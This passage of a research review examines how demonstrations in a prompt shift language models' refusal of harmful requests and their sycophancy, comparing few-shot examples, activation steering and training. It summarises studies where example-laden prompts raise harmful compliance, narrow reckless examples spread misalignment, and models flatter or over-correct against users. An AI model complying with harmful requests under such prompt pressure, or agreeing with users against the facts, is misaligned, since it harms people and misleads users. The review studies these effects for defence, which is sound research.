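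Prompt length is another possible cause. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku's refusals of questions with a false premise rose from 0% to 89.6% as the context grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), the refusal rates of models working as agents shifted unpredictably as the context grew. Dai and Patel did not test neutral text of the same length, so they cannot separate the effect of harmless examples from the effect of a longer prompt. Length cannot be the only cause, because harmful examples also lengthen the prompt but raise compliance.

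Distance is easier to rule out because the harmless examples came first in these tests, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the final request. With 32 examples of each kind, however, changing only their order moved compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but by no more than 2 in GPT-OSS. Examples near the request had the most influence, which fits the earlier finding that a safety example works best at the end of a prompt. The regression has no term for order, so its coefficients apply only to the arrangement that Dai and Patel used.

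They suggest that GPT-OSS showed slight amplification because its safety training covered long runs of harmful examples but not mixtures. They did not test this hypothesis.

### The role of training stage

OLMo's developers release the model at several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when it became insensitive to harmless examples. The first stage they tested follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. The next follows direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely. The final model has also had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

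| Stage of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ | Odds multiplied by, with 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +0.092 | 1.38 |
| After DPO | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Final model | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |

After SFT, harmless examples in the prompt made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. This effect disappeared after DPO and did not return after reinforcement learning, which lowered compliance overall. One possible explanation is that SFT leaves refusal tied to general cooperativeness, so a prompt full of helpful answers also weakens refusal, and that preference training separates the two.

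In their abstract, Dai and Patel call preference optimisation "the critical training stage" that prevents amplification, and in their discussion they call DPO the essential stage. Their summary of the same results is more cautious, saying only that preference optimisation "coincides with" the change. The stronger wording is defensible for OLMo in one sense, because each version was trained from the one before and DPO was the only stage between the first two. But a training stage combines a method with data, so the change could come from learning by comparison, or from particular examples in the preference data that more SFT could also have taught. Results from one family of models also cannot show that preference training has this effect in others. Dai and Patel acknowledge that it is still open whether the model's internal representations of refusal and cooperation separated.

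### Copying a format without complying

The reasoning experiments showed that demonstrations can teach a model how to end an answer without improving its mathematics. Dai and Patel tested whether demonstrations can similarly change the form of a reply without changing whether the model refuses. They started every example reply with the same words, either a neutral label or a phrase expressing willingness to help, and counted how often the model's own replies started that way.

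Llama often copied the opening and then refused. In prompts with 32 examples of each kind, 86.9% of its refusals began with the neutral label and 51.5% with the willing phrase. Its use of the label also did not track its compliance. As the harmful share rose from a quarter to three quarters, label use stayed between 86% and 92% of all replies, while compliance went from 10.5 points below the zero-shot rate to 17.0 points above it. OLMo also copied the willing phrase in about 15–18% of its refusals.

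When the examples opened with the willing phrase, scoring by phrase match could therefore have counted about half of Llama's refusals as compliance.

Gemma used the willing phrase in 52.1% of the replies that complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides any format it has picked up from the examples. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a coherent refusal would leave out a promise to help anyway. The neutral label is a fairer test, but Gemma used it in at most 2.9% of all its replies, so there was hardly any copying to override. GPT-OSS usually gave a standard refusal that began with neither the phrase nor the label.

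Dai and Patel say that different mechanisms govern format and compliance. Two mechanisms would explain the different patterns of behaviour they found, but they did not examine the models' activations to identify either one.

### Narrow examples and broader misbehaviour

Besides making a model comply with harmful requests, bad examples on one topic may make it behave badly on others. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, after retraining models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic or otherwise troubling replies to general prompts. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on flawed code presented as teaching material.

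In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt can produce the same kind of effect without retraining. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which part of the context matters. They presented the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports either as demonstrations or as extracts from documents. The models then answered 64 other questions, many about their own wishes and values. Another model scored each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

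The table shows the share of misaligned answers with financial advice in the prompt.

| Model | Answers per condition | Advice as demonstrations | Advice as documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 640 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 128 | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 128 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | 32 each | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For Gemini, the effect was similar with sports advice (32.3% versus 0.8%), and it appeared with all ten sets of examples that Liu and colleagues drew for each topic. It also extended to 35 questions with no connection to money, physical risk, health or crime, where 28.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial demonstrations and 1.1% after the documents. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found a similar-sized gap.

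GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 each gave no misaligned answers out of 32, but the true rate for each could still be as high as about 11%, roughly the rate measured in Grok. The results do suggest that these models are much less susceptible than Gemini. Liu and colleagues also tested several open Qwen and Mistral models with up to 128 examples and found no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

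The effect weakened with more examples. Gemini's rate was 40.6% with two financial demonstrations, 39.7% with eight, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The evidence formula predicts the opposite if each example counts towards the same behaviour. However, this test used only one set of examples, so the decline could be due to which examples were added, or to the longer prompt, rather than to the number of examples.

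A separate experiment varied both the content of the documents and whether the model was told to continue in their style. On the 35 unrelated questions, reckless advice without the instruction led to misaligned answers at most 1.4% of the time, and safe advice with the instruction never did. Reckless advice with the instruction led to them 54.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce this pattern, since a model told to imitate reckless text should give reckless answers. The demonstrations came with no such instruction, so they are stronger evidence that misalignment spreads unprompted, but there too the model may have been continuing a pattern rather than adopting lasting bad values.

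The prompt's layout also mattered. When the reckless advice appeared in real earlier turns of the chat, without an instruction to continue, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time. Gemini's rate on the same questions was 53–68% when a single message contained all the demonstrations. Estimates from one layout may therefore not apply to the other, and Dai and Patel used only earlier turns.

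A system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence removed the measured effect in Gemini, even when the user's message included an instruction to continue the pattern. In each of four comparisons, the rate fell from 40–56% to 0 out of 105 answers. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed prompts, not attacks adapted to the system message, so they do not present the message as a general defence.

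### Long conversations in developers' tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports safety results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In some tests, another model plays a user who gradually steers a conversation towards harm, and the conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In the child-safety tests, 84% of conversations passed without a system prompt, and all passed with the one used on Anthropic's consumer site. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it adds to its products.

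Reviewers at the company found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and according to the card, sustaining its judgments over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement". Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, compared with Opus 5, results improved in multi-turn tests about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

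These tests resemble the experiments with harmful examples in one respect, because a model's concession stays in the conversation as an example of compliance. But the simulated user also changes the request and the reasons given for it, so a failure cannot be traced to the earlier replies alone. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) has the same limitation. All the models it tested became more likely to comply as a persistent user continued, but accumulated context may not be the only cause. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no separate test with many demonstrations of compliance, which would be needed to compare that model with the four that Dai and Patel studied.

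## Examples and sycophantic answers

Demonstrations can also show how an assistant treats a user's beliefs. Most experiments of this kind try to reduce sycophancy by showing an assistant that corrects its users. A model could learn from these examples to disagree with users in general, including those who are right, which is a danger similar to over-refusal.

### What each kind of example could teach

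The demonstrations below differ in whether the user is right and whether the assistant agrees. Each one fits a sensible rule or an intended effect, but it also fits a cruder rule that would produce the same reply.

| Demonstration | Intended lesson | Shortcut that fits equally well |
|---|---|---|
| A user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the assistant replies that it is Canberra | Check the user's claim | Reject whatever the user suggests |
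| A user thinks that it is Canberra, and the assistant agrees and explains | Check the claim, then confirm it | Accept whatever the user suggests |
| A user thinks that it is Sydney, and the assistant agrees | Put agreement before accuracy | Give false answers |

If every example in a prompt corrects the user, the examples are consistent with both checking the user's claims and rejecting them automatically. Similarly, examples that only show refusals of harmful requests are consistent with refusing everything. A single example of agreeing with a user who is right is strong evidence for checking.

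The shortcut may be less of a threat than this suggests. Chat models seldom reject everything a user says, so automatic rejection probably starts out unlikely. Including reasons in the example replies may also help, as it did in Kim and Kim's safety examples. An explanation of why Canberra is the capital is harder to reuse for another question than "Actually, that's not right."

Researchers use demonstrations of agreement with a mistaken user mainly to make a model sycophantic on purpose. To find out whether the model has learned to accept every suggestion or to give false answers, they can test it with a user who is right. The model will then answer correctly only in the first case.

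### A test in which the user is sometimes right

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the user suggests the right answer to 50 of them and a wrong answer to the other 50. Without suggestions, the model would answer 80 correctly, 40 in each half, and none of its wrong answers would match the user's. The table shows four ways the model could treat the suggestions.

| Treatment of suggestions | Correct when the user is right (of 50) | Correct when the user is wrong (of 50) | Wrong suggestions adopted | Accuracy |
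|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Rejects all of them | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Ignores them | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| Changes its answer only for a good reason | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90% |

The last row assumes that the user gives a good reason in the ten cases where the user is right and the model is wrong.

A model that rejects every suggestion is never sycophantic, but it has the lowest accuracy of the four. It abandons 40 answers that it would have got right if the user had said nothing. A model that ignores the user keeps those answers but misses 10 useful corrections.

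The last three rows would look the same in a test where every user is mistaken, because in each the model gives 40 correct answers out of 50 and adopts no wrong suggestions. An experimenter who used such a test could therefore conclude that correcting demonstrations had made a model more honest when they had only made it more likely to disagree with users.

### Few-shot baselines that disagree

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to reduce sycophancy with demonstrations and found no improvement. Their paper, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, mainly studied further training, but it also tested few-shot prompting on the "Are you sure?" challenge from Sharma and colleagues' test. Without demonstrations, Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9% of questions and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.1%. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 95.3% and 36.4%. Both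 models therefore had plenty of room to improve when demonstrations were added.

Training on examples did reduce sycophancy in the same study. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained only the 64 attention heads most involved in the behaviour, the share of correct answers that Llama-2-13B kept after a challenge rose from 18.9% to 86.7%. The training conversations showed a model keeping its correct answers and revising its wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 47.0% before the challenge and 47.6% after it. Since it still gave up about 13% of its correct answers, it must have corrected a similar number of wrong ones, which means it had not simply learned to keep its first answer.

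Two years later, Chen, Feng and colleagues found that demonstrations raised honesty by 11.7 points and cut sycophancy by 13.4 points on average, a result relevant mainly to the comparison with steering. They used sets of three or eight demonstrations, each with step-by-step reasoning. They tested sets made up entirely of corrections or entirely of honest agreements, but no mixed sets.

Differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The earlier study used models from 2023, and its user challenges the model's answer without suggesting another. In the later study, the user states an opinion along with the question. A demonstration that corrects a stated opinion may do little for a model that gives in when the user only expresses doubt, especially since Chen, Ying and colleagues traced these two behaviours to different attention heads.

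It is also unclear what the later demonstrations taught. As described earlier, eight demonstrations of honest agreement raised Qwen-2.5-7B's honesty rate well above either baseline. If the model had learned to accept every suggestion, it should have become less honest with mistaken users. It may instead have learned to reason before answering, or to end its reply in the format the scoring software required.

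*Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of sycophantic examples in the prompt to see how a model picks up the trait. This design can show whether more examples produce more sycophancy, but not whether corrective examples would remove it, or whether a model that has learned to agree can still recognise when a user is right.

Experiments that compare different numbers of examples also need to control for the added text. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that context such as earlier conversations or a stored user profile can make a model more sycophantic, even though it isn't a demonstration. A suitable control could be ordinary exchanges of the same length in which the user offers no opinion.

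### An instruction against ten worked examples

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) compared a plain instruction against sycophancy with a longer prompt that included ten examples. They used 500 yes-or-no questions from debate websites, such as whether video games make children smarter. They followed each question with a suggested answer, worded with low, medium or high certainty and in one of four grammatical forms, including a plain statement ("It is certainly the case") and a command to consider the claim.

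Their score compares how often the model says yes when the prompt suggests yes (P₊) and when it suggests no (P₋):

S = log₁₀ [(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

The constant τ is one millionth and only prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes to 60% of the questions after a suggestion of yes and to 30% after a suggestion of no, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means the suggestion made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tended to answer against it.

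The score depends partly on which answer the experimenter counts. If "no" answers are counted, the same model scores only 0.24, because it answers "no" to 70% of the questions after a suggestion of "no" and to 40% after a suggestion of "yes". The debate questions have no agreed answers, so the score measures how much a suggestion changes the model's answers rather than factual sycophancy.

The plain instruction told the model not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise affect its answer. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less sycophantic but remained somewhat so, while Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic. The instruction helped least when the user's suggestion sounded most certain.

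The longer prompt kept the instruction and added ten fixed examples, in each of which the assistant works through five steps. It gives its reaction to the user's suggestion, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, judges the question from general knowledge, states what it would say if it ignored the user's assumption, and gives its final answer. Bhalla and Gligorić call this counterfactual reasoning because the assistant considers what would change if the user had said something else.

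The table shows S for suggestions made with high certainty. The middle column averages the published scores for the four grammatical forms.

| Model | No instruction or examples | Instruction, five steps and ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
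| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Four models ended close to zero. Gemma improved but still said yes about 2.3 times as often when the prompt suggested it. Haiku already went against highly certain suggestions and continued to do so. At medium certainty, its average score was roughly zero without any help and fell to −0.24 with the longer prompt, so the longer prompt created a bias against the user at that level. Bhalla and Gligorić describe a larger improvement for Opus, from 1.40 to 0.02, but 1.40 is close to its score for commands alone.

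These results do not isolate the effect of the examples, because the longer prompt also introduced the five steps and let the model write them out, whereas the plain instruction allowed it only a single token. Separating the effects would take two more conditions, one that describes the steps without examples and one that gives the ten questions and final answers without the steps. Bhalla and Gligorić also tested the same debate examples on moral judgements and on choices between two written answers, and S fell for most models. The examples therefore do not have to match the topic of the test for S to fall, but those tests also included the steps.

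The assistant ends up agreeing with the user's suggestion in five of the ten examples and disagreeing in the other five, so a rule of always rejecting the suggestion would not fit the final answers. However, the assistant's reaction in the opening step opposes the user in all ten, which might be why Haiku overcorrected. Nobody has tested a version with a more balanced opening step.

Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether a model could still respond to evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet the longer prompt and 100 debate questions, some with a paragraph of evidence before the suggestion. Sonnet clearly still responded. When the prompt suggested yes, it said yes 42–43% of the time without evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence. But they did not repeat the test without the examples, so the examples might have weakened Sonnet's response to evidence. They also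 did not run the test on other models, including Haiku, which showed the clearest overcorrection.

### Sycophancy as too much weight on a claim

Resisting a suggestion and learning from evidence may depend on the same ability. Shapira and colleagues call it in-context updating, which means revising an answer because of information in the prompt. On their account, factual sycophancy occurs when a model updates too much on a user's unsupported statement. The common alternative explanation is that training has taught models to agree with users to gain their approval.

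To compare these explanations, they attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. Experts and textbooks influenced the four tested models much more than the user did, but the user had more influence than a friend or stranger with no stated expertise. A source also had more influence when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a professor supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often than the user's.

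In another experiment, the prompt told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and that its score depended only on being correct. The user's mistake shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Separate checks showed that the models could distinguish the two cases and act on the difference. This is good evidence that the models were not simply trying to please the reader, though a habit that began as approval-seeking in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

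If sycophancy is a form of updating, a less sycophantic model may also be harder to correct. The two Claude models fit this pattern. As described earlier, Opus 5 followed users far less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also followed trustworthy sources far less often (27% against 98%). Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were correct answers to questions it had got wrong, so a model that accepted every suggestion would end up right half the time, as would a model that rejected every one. Neither Opus 5's low rate nor Sonnet 5's high rate is therefore an advantage in itself. The averages do not show how well each model separates good suggestions from bad ones, which is the ability that matters.

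Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with two system prompts that warned only about claims from the user, and by steering the activations of two open models. Models that became less likely to follow users also became less likely to follow reliable sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

They then looked for a shared cause inside the open models. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. On new questions with familiar wording, the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. The change also weakened the effect of correct information. When the model was initially wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86, compared with 6.14 before the change.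 When a user gave the right answer instead, they rose by 2.95, compared with 5.91 before.

A search for weights that support updating from reliable sources found many of the same weights as the sycophancy search. The two sets of 1,000 shared 30% of their weights in Qwen2.5-7B and 39% in Llama. A set chosen for plain factual recall shared at most 1% with the sycophancy set, so question answering alone does not explain the overlap. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples recovered 70% of the same weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama. These figures are well above the overlap between the two kinds of updating, so parts of the mechanism may serve only one of them.

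### What carries over to demonstrations

In one of their control experiments, Shapira and colleagues replaced the category names in two classification tasks with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out what the words meant from eight or twelve labelled examples. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed the 1,000 weights. They did not test whether correcting demonstrations reduce sycophancy.

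| Model | Film reviews, eight examples | News topics, twelve examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 88% | 42% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% → 68% | 35% → 39% |

Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed. But the models could still learn tasks from demonstrations after becoming much less responsive to claims in the prompt, so the two behaviors seem to depend on partly different weights.

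Demonstrations that correct mistaken users may still involve the trade-off. Even with its ability to learn from examples intact, a model could learn from them to give all claims less weight. It would then resist both mistaken users and reliable sources, as it did with the system prompts. An experiment on demonstrations can test for this by also measuring how often the model accepts a well-supported correction.

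Demonstrations may have one advantage over a general warning, because they can show a model when to change its answer and when to keep it. In one example, the assistant could reject a bare assertion, and in the next, it could change its answer after the user cites a reliable reference. The ten examples in *SWAY* contain no such evidence, and the system prompts in Shapira and colleagues' study contain no examples, so neither experiment tests this idea.

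Some methods for reducing sycophancy may also make it harder for a model to learn from demonstrations in the same prompt. In the arbitrary-label tasks, a system prompt that asked the model to consider whether the user was correct lowered Llama's accuracy on news topics from 42% to 29%. Steering lowered Llama's accuracy on film reviews from 90% to 67%. Qwen showed no such losses, so the problem does not affect every model, but a developer who combines these methods with demonstrations should check that the model can still learn from the demonstrations.

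The benefit of examples that correct factual errors, such as a wrong capital city, may not extend to other kinds of sycophancy. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or validation of their personal decisions.

### Training that reduces justified updating

Training experiments measure the drawback more directly. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer a question and then sent a second message. If the answer was correct, the user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the answer was wrong, the message supplied a reference note that supported the correct one. Giving way in the first case is unsupported yielding, and switching to the correct answer in the second is rational updating.

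Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded in 70.5% of cases and updated in 60.7%, averaged over four sets of questions. Qwen3-8B yielded in only 17.1% but still updated in 53.7%. The two behaviours therefore need not vary together across models, which qualifies the pattern Shapira and colleagues found.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. In one version, the better reply always resisted pressure. The joint version also included pairs in which the better reply accepted evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A good result is a fall in yielding to pressure and a rise in updating on evidence.

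| Questions | Resistance only: yielding / updating | Joint: yielding / updating |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 / +0.1 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 / +9.6 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| Checking claims (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 / −53.7 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

Training for resistance reduced yielding on all four question sets, but on claim checking, justified updating fell far more than unjustified yielding did. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, updating on claim checking fell by 48.9 points. Updating improved on obscure facts, so an evaluation on one set of questions could miss the loss entirely.

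Joint training mostly fixed the problem for this model, although the model yielded more on mathematics. Across all four models, joint training improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3, which already yielded little, benefited least. Activation steering and ordinary fine-tuning on the better replies produced the same kind of trade-off.

A possible reason is that yielding and updating use many of the same parts of a model. On the misconception questions, Ma and colleagues ranked the components that contributed most to each behaviour. Of the top 50 neurons on each list, 32 to 45 appeared on both, depending on the model. Pressure and evidence also caused average changes in activation that pointed in broadly similar directions. This agrees with the weight-removal experiments, although the methods differ and the overlap here is larger.

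In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) report more encouraging results from another training method. They distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring the evidence provided, and reward a model for avoiding each. The reward's five parts cover resistance to pressure, use of the context, consistency, unnecessary agreement and factual accuracy. Training with this reward reduced sycophancy on all their measures in five models, and removing individual parts indicated that each affected a different aspect of behaviour. Training may be able to separate behaviours that were entangled at the start, so this result is compatible with the finding of shared components.

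A prompt whose demonstrations are all corrections is the closest parallel to resistance-only training, while one that also shows the assistant accepting good evidence resembles joint training. The results are only a weak reason to prefer the mixed prompt, because training changes the weights over many examples and a prompt with eight demonstrations does not change them. None of these training studies measured the effect of demonstrations alone on how much a model updates.

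### The link to refusal

A sycophantic model might also be more likely to comply with harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this by training three Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. They define sycophancy as excessive flattery and validation, which is broader than agreement with a false claim. They then gave the models 296 harmful requests, both directly and with added text that appealed to the user's relationship with the assistant and told it to comply.

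The sycophantic training weakened refusal under this pressure in every model.

| Model | Change in refusal under pressure after sycophantic training | Gain over that training when a sycophancy direction was added during it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −7.8 points | +17.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 points | +14.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −27.7 points | +26.4 points |

In the two larger models, the published changes imply that refusal under pressure fell from a little over 90% to about 65%.

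The last column comes from a method that adds a sycophancy-related direction to the activations while the model trains on the same replies. Because the direction already makes sycophantic replies more likely, training changes the weights less. The experimenters then remove the direction, which leaves the model less sycophantic than ordinary training would. These models regained more than half of the lost refusals, and the smallest one refused more often than it had before any training.

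The method reduced sycophancy but did not reliably increase refusal of direct requests. In one comparison, it lowered the 2B model's sycophancy rate by 43.0 points relative to ordinary training, but direct refusals fell by 7.1 points. In the 35B model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and direct refusals rose by only 1.7 points. Adding random directions could improve direct refusal as much or more. A less sycophantic model is therefore not generally safer, and any benefit seems to depend on pressure from the user.

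Even the result under pressure has more than one explanation. The added text contained both an explicit instruction to comply and a social appeal, so the models may have become more obedient rather than more eager to please. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, and the main comparison had no model trained on the same number of independent, non-sycophantic replies, so fine-tuning itself may explain the result. Harmful requests were also one of the seven situations that Wang, Zou and Wu used to identify sycophancy. If the training replies covered the same situations, some of them showed the assistant complying with harmful requests, which would weaken refusal without any general link to sycophancy.

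The same effect has not been shown for demonstrations. Wang, Zou and Wu changed the models' weights, while the few-shot tests and *SWAY* measured agreement, not refusal. The nearest evidence comes from Dai and Patel, whose harmless examples made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with harmful requests. But those examples showed ordinary help, not an assistant endorsing something false. A direct test would compare refusal rates on harmful requests, with and without pressure, after demonstrations in which the assistant either agrees with or corrects false claims about the same factual questions. It would also need harmless requests, since a prompt full of corrections might make a model more likely to refuse those too.

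## Examples and activation steering compared

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model can add correcting examples to the prompt or change the model's activations directly. Few studies have tested both on the same questions. The two main comparisons, both on sycophancy, appear to give opposite results.

### How CAA makes and uses its vector

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used 1,000 such questions for sycophancy and 408 for refusal. For each question, they ran the model on two texts that differed only in the answer letter at the end and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

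v = (1/n) × sum over n questions of [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Here a is the list of activations at one chosen layer. When the model writes a reply, the software adds the vector to that layer's activations at every token after the user's prompt:

new activations = a + m·v

The multiplier m is the steering strength in the additive formula for log-odds. In an invented example with only two activations per layer (real models have thousands), the sycophantic answers to two questions give (4, 1) and (5, 3), and the opposite answers give (1, 2) and (4, 0). The differences are (3, −1) and (1, 3), which average to (2, 1). With a multiplier of −1, steering changes activations of (6, 2) to (4, 1).

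The effect of steering depends on the layer where the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They chose the layers using the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used to measure the final effect, which slightly favours CAA. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked when added at some earlier layers, but it lost most of its effect when added from about layer 17 onward.

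CAA therefore requires access to the model's activations, a set of contrast pairs and a search over layers, while a few-shot prompt requires only the text of a few exchanges.

### Two versions of one comparison

The first version of the CAA paper, from December 2023, compared the method with few-shot prompts on sycophancy in Llama 2. The prompts included examples of sycophantic agreement and of its opposite. The examples reduced sycophancy less than CAA did, but increased it more.

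The final version replaced this comparison with one against system prompts. Panickssery and colleagues explain that in their initial experiments, few-shot prompting was less effective than system prompts on the behaviours they tested, but they give no figures. They acknowledge that more effort on the prompts might have produced better results.

The table shows their results for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour, at steering multipliers of −1, 0 and +1.

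| System prompt | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 |
| Encourages the behaviour | 0.82 / 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.67 / 0.63 |
| Discourages the behaviour | 0.41 / 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.55 / 0.60 / 0.57 |

Without a system prompt, steering moved refusal across a range of 0.30 but sycophancy across only 0.07. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly less sycophantic in all three rows, while the encouraging system prompt raised sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.67. For both behaviours, the system prompt was better at increasing the behaviour and CAA was better at reducing it. The first version reported the same pattern with examples in place of the system prompt.

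The large effect on refusal may not carry over to free text. In the 7-billion-weight model, the same multipliers moved the probability of the answer letter for refusing from 0.42 to 0.89. But when GPT-4 rated the model's written replies for refusal on a ten-point scale, the averages barely changed, at 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62. Sycophancy ratings rose with the multiplier, from 0.26 to 0.58 to 1.26, but stayed near the bottom of the scale.

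The sycophancy questions came from sets about political views and research on language processing. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, so these results measure agreement with a user's opinions more than factual sycophancy.

### The apparent reversal in the PAS study

Chen, Feng and colleagues compared few-shot prompts and CAA with their own steering method, PCA-guided activation scaling (PAS). They argue that a single vector cannot capture sycophancy because it has several dimensions. Like CAA, PAS starts from pairs of prompts, here 200 pairs made from general-knowledge questions. Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)", but option A is the user's wrong suggestion in one and the model's own unprompted answer in the other.

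Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which the differences between paired activations vary most. The method keeps the top 100 or 150 directions and splits every activation into the part that lies along them, z, and the remainder, r. While the model runs, the software rescales both parts:

new activations = μ + β²z + βr

The constant μ is the average difference from the pairs. A β of 1 changes nothing, and a β of 1.5 multiplies z by 2.25 and r by 1.5. Chen, Feng and colleagues found that β values above 1 made models more honest and values below 1 more sycophantic, but they make no claim about why.

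The comparison covers Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets. NLPClaim pairs artificial claims about language tasks with a user's opinion, Feedback comes from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test, and Math adds a user's suggestion to competition problems. The table shows the largest shift each method produced in each direction, in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the strength setting and the outcome, which is +1 if every increase in strength moves the outcome in the intended direction.

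| Method | Sycophancy reduced by | Sycophancy increased by | Honesty raised by | Honesty lowered by | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 13.4 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 6.3 | +0.46 |
| CAA | 13.2 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 15.5 | −0.12 |
| PAS | 15.4 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 18.0 | +0.92 |

These figures seem to reverse the earlier result. Examples now match CAA at reducing sycophancy and do much worse at increasing it.

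The difference in the second column arises because none of the prompts was meant to increase sycophancy, whereas CAA could use a multiplier chosen to increase it. All the prompts showed honest corrections or honest agreement, so the 5.0 points are an unwanted side effect. The first version of the CAA paper did test examples of sycophantic agreement, and they worked better than steering, so the two studies do not conflict on this point.

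### The baseline behind the averages

The near tie in reducing sycophancy is also unreliable. Qwen's honesty rate on Feedback without examples or steering differs widely between the few-shot and CAA results, and most of the other combinations have the same problem. The table shows sycophancy rates in per cent, and its first two columns of figures should describe the same unmodified model.

| Dataset and model | No steering (CAA results) | No examples (few-shot results) | 3 corrections | 8 corrections | 8 honest agreements |
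|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPClaim, Gemma | 61.0 | 74.4 | 43.9 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| NLPClaim, Qwen | 74.4 | 45.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| NLPClaim, Llama | 86.4 | 53.1 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 50.6 |
| Feedback, Gemma | 25.0 | 56.9 | 38.8 | 56.9 | 38.8 |
| Feedback, Qwen | 43.1 | 81.9 | 44.0 | 31.9 | 20.7 |
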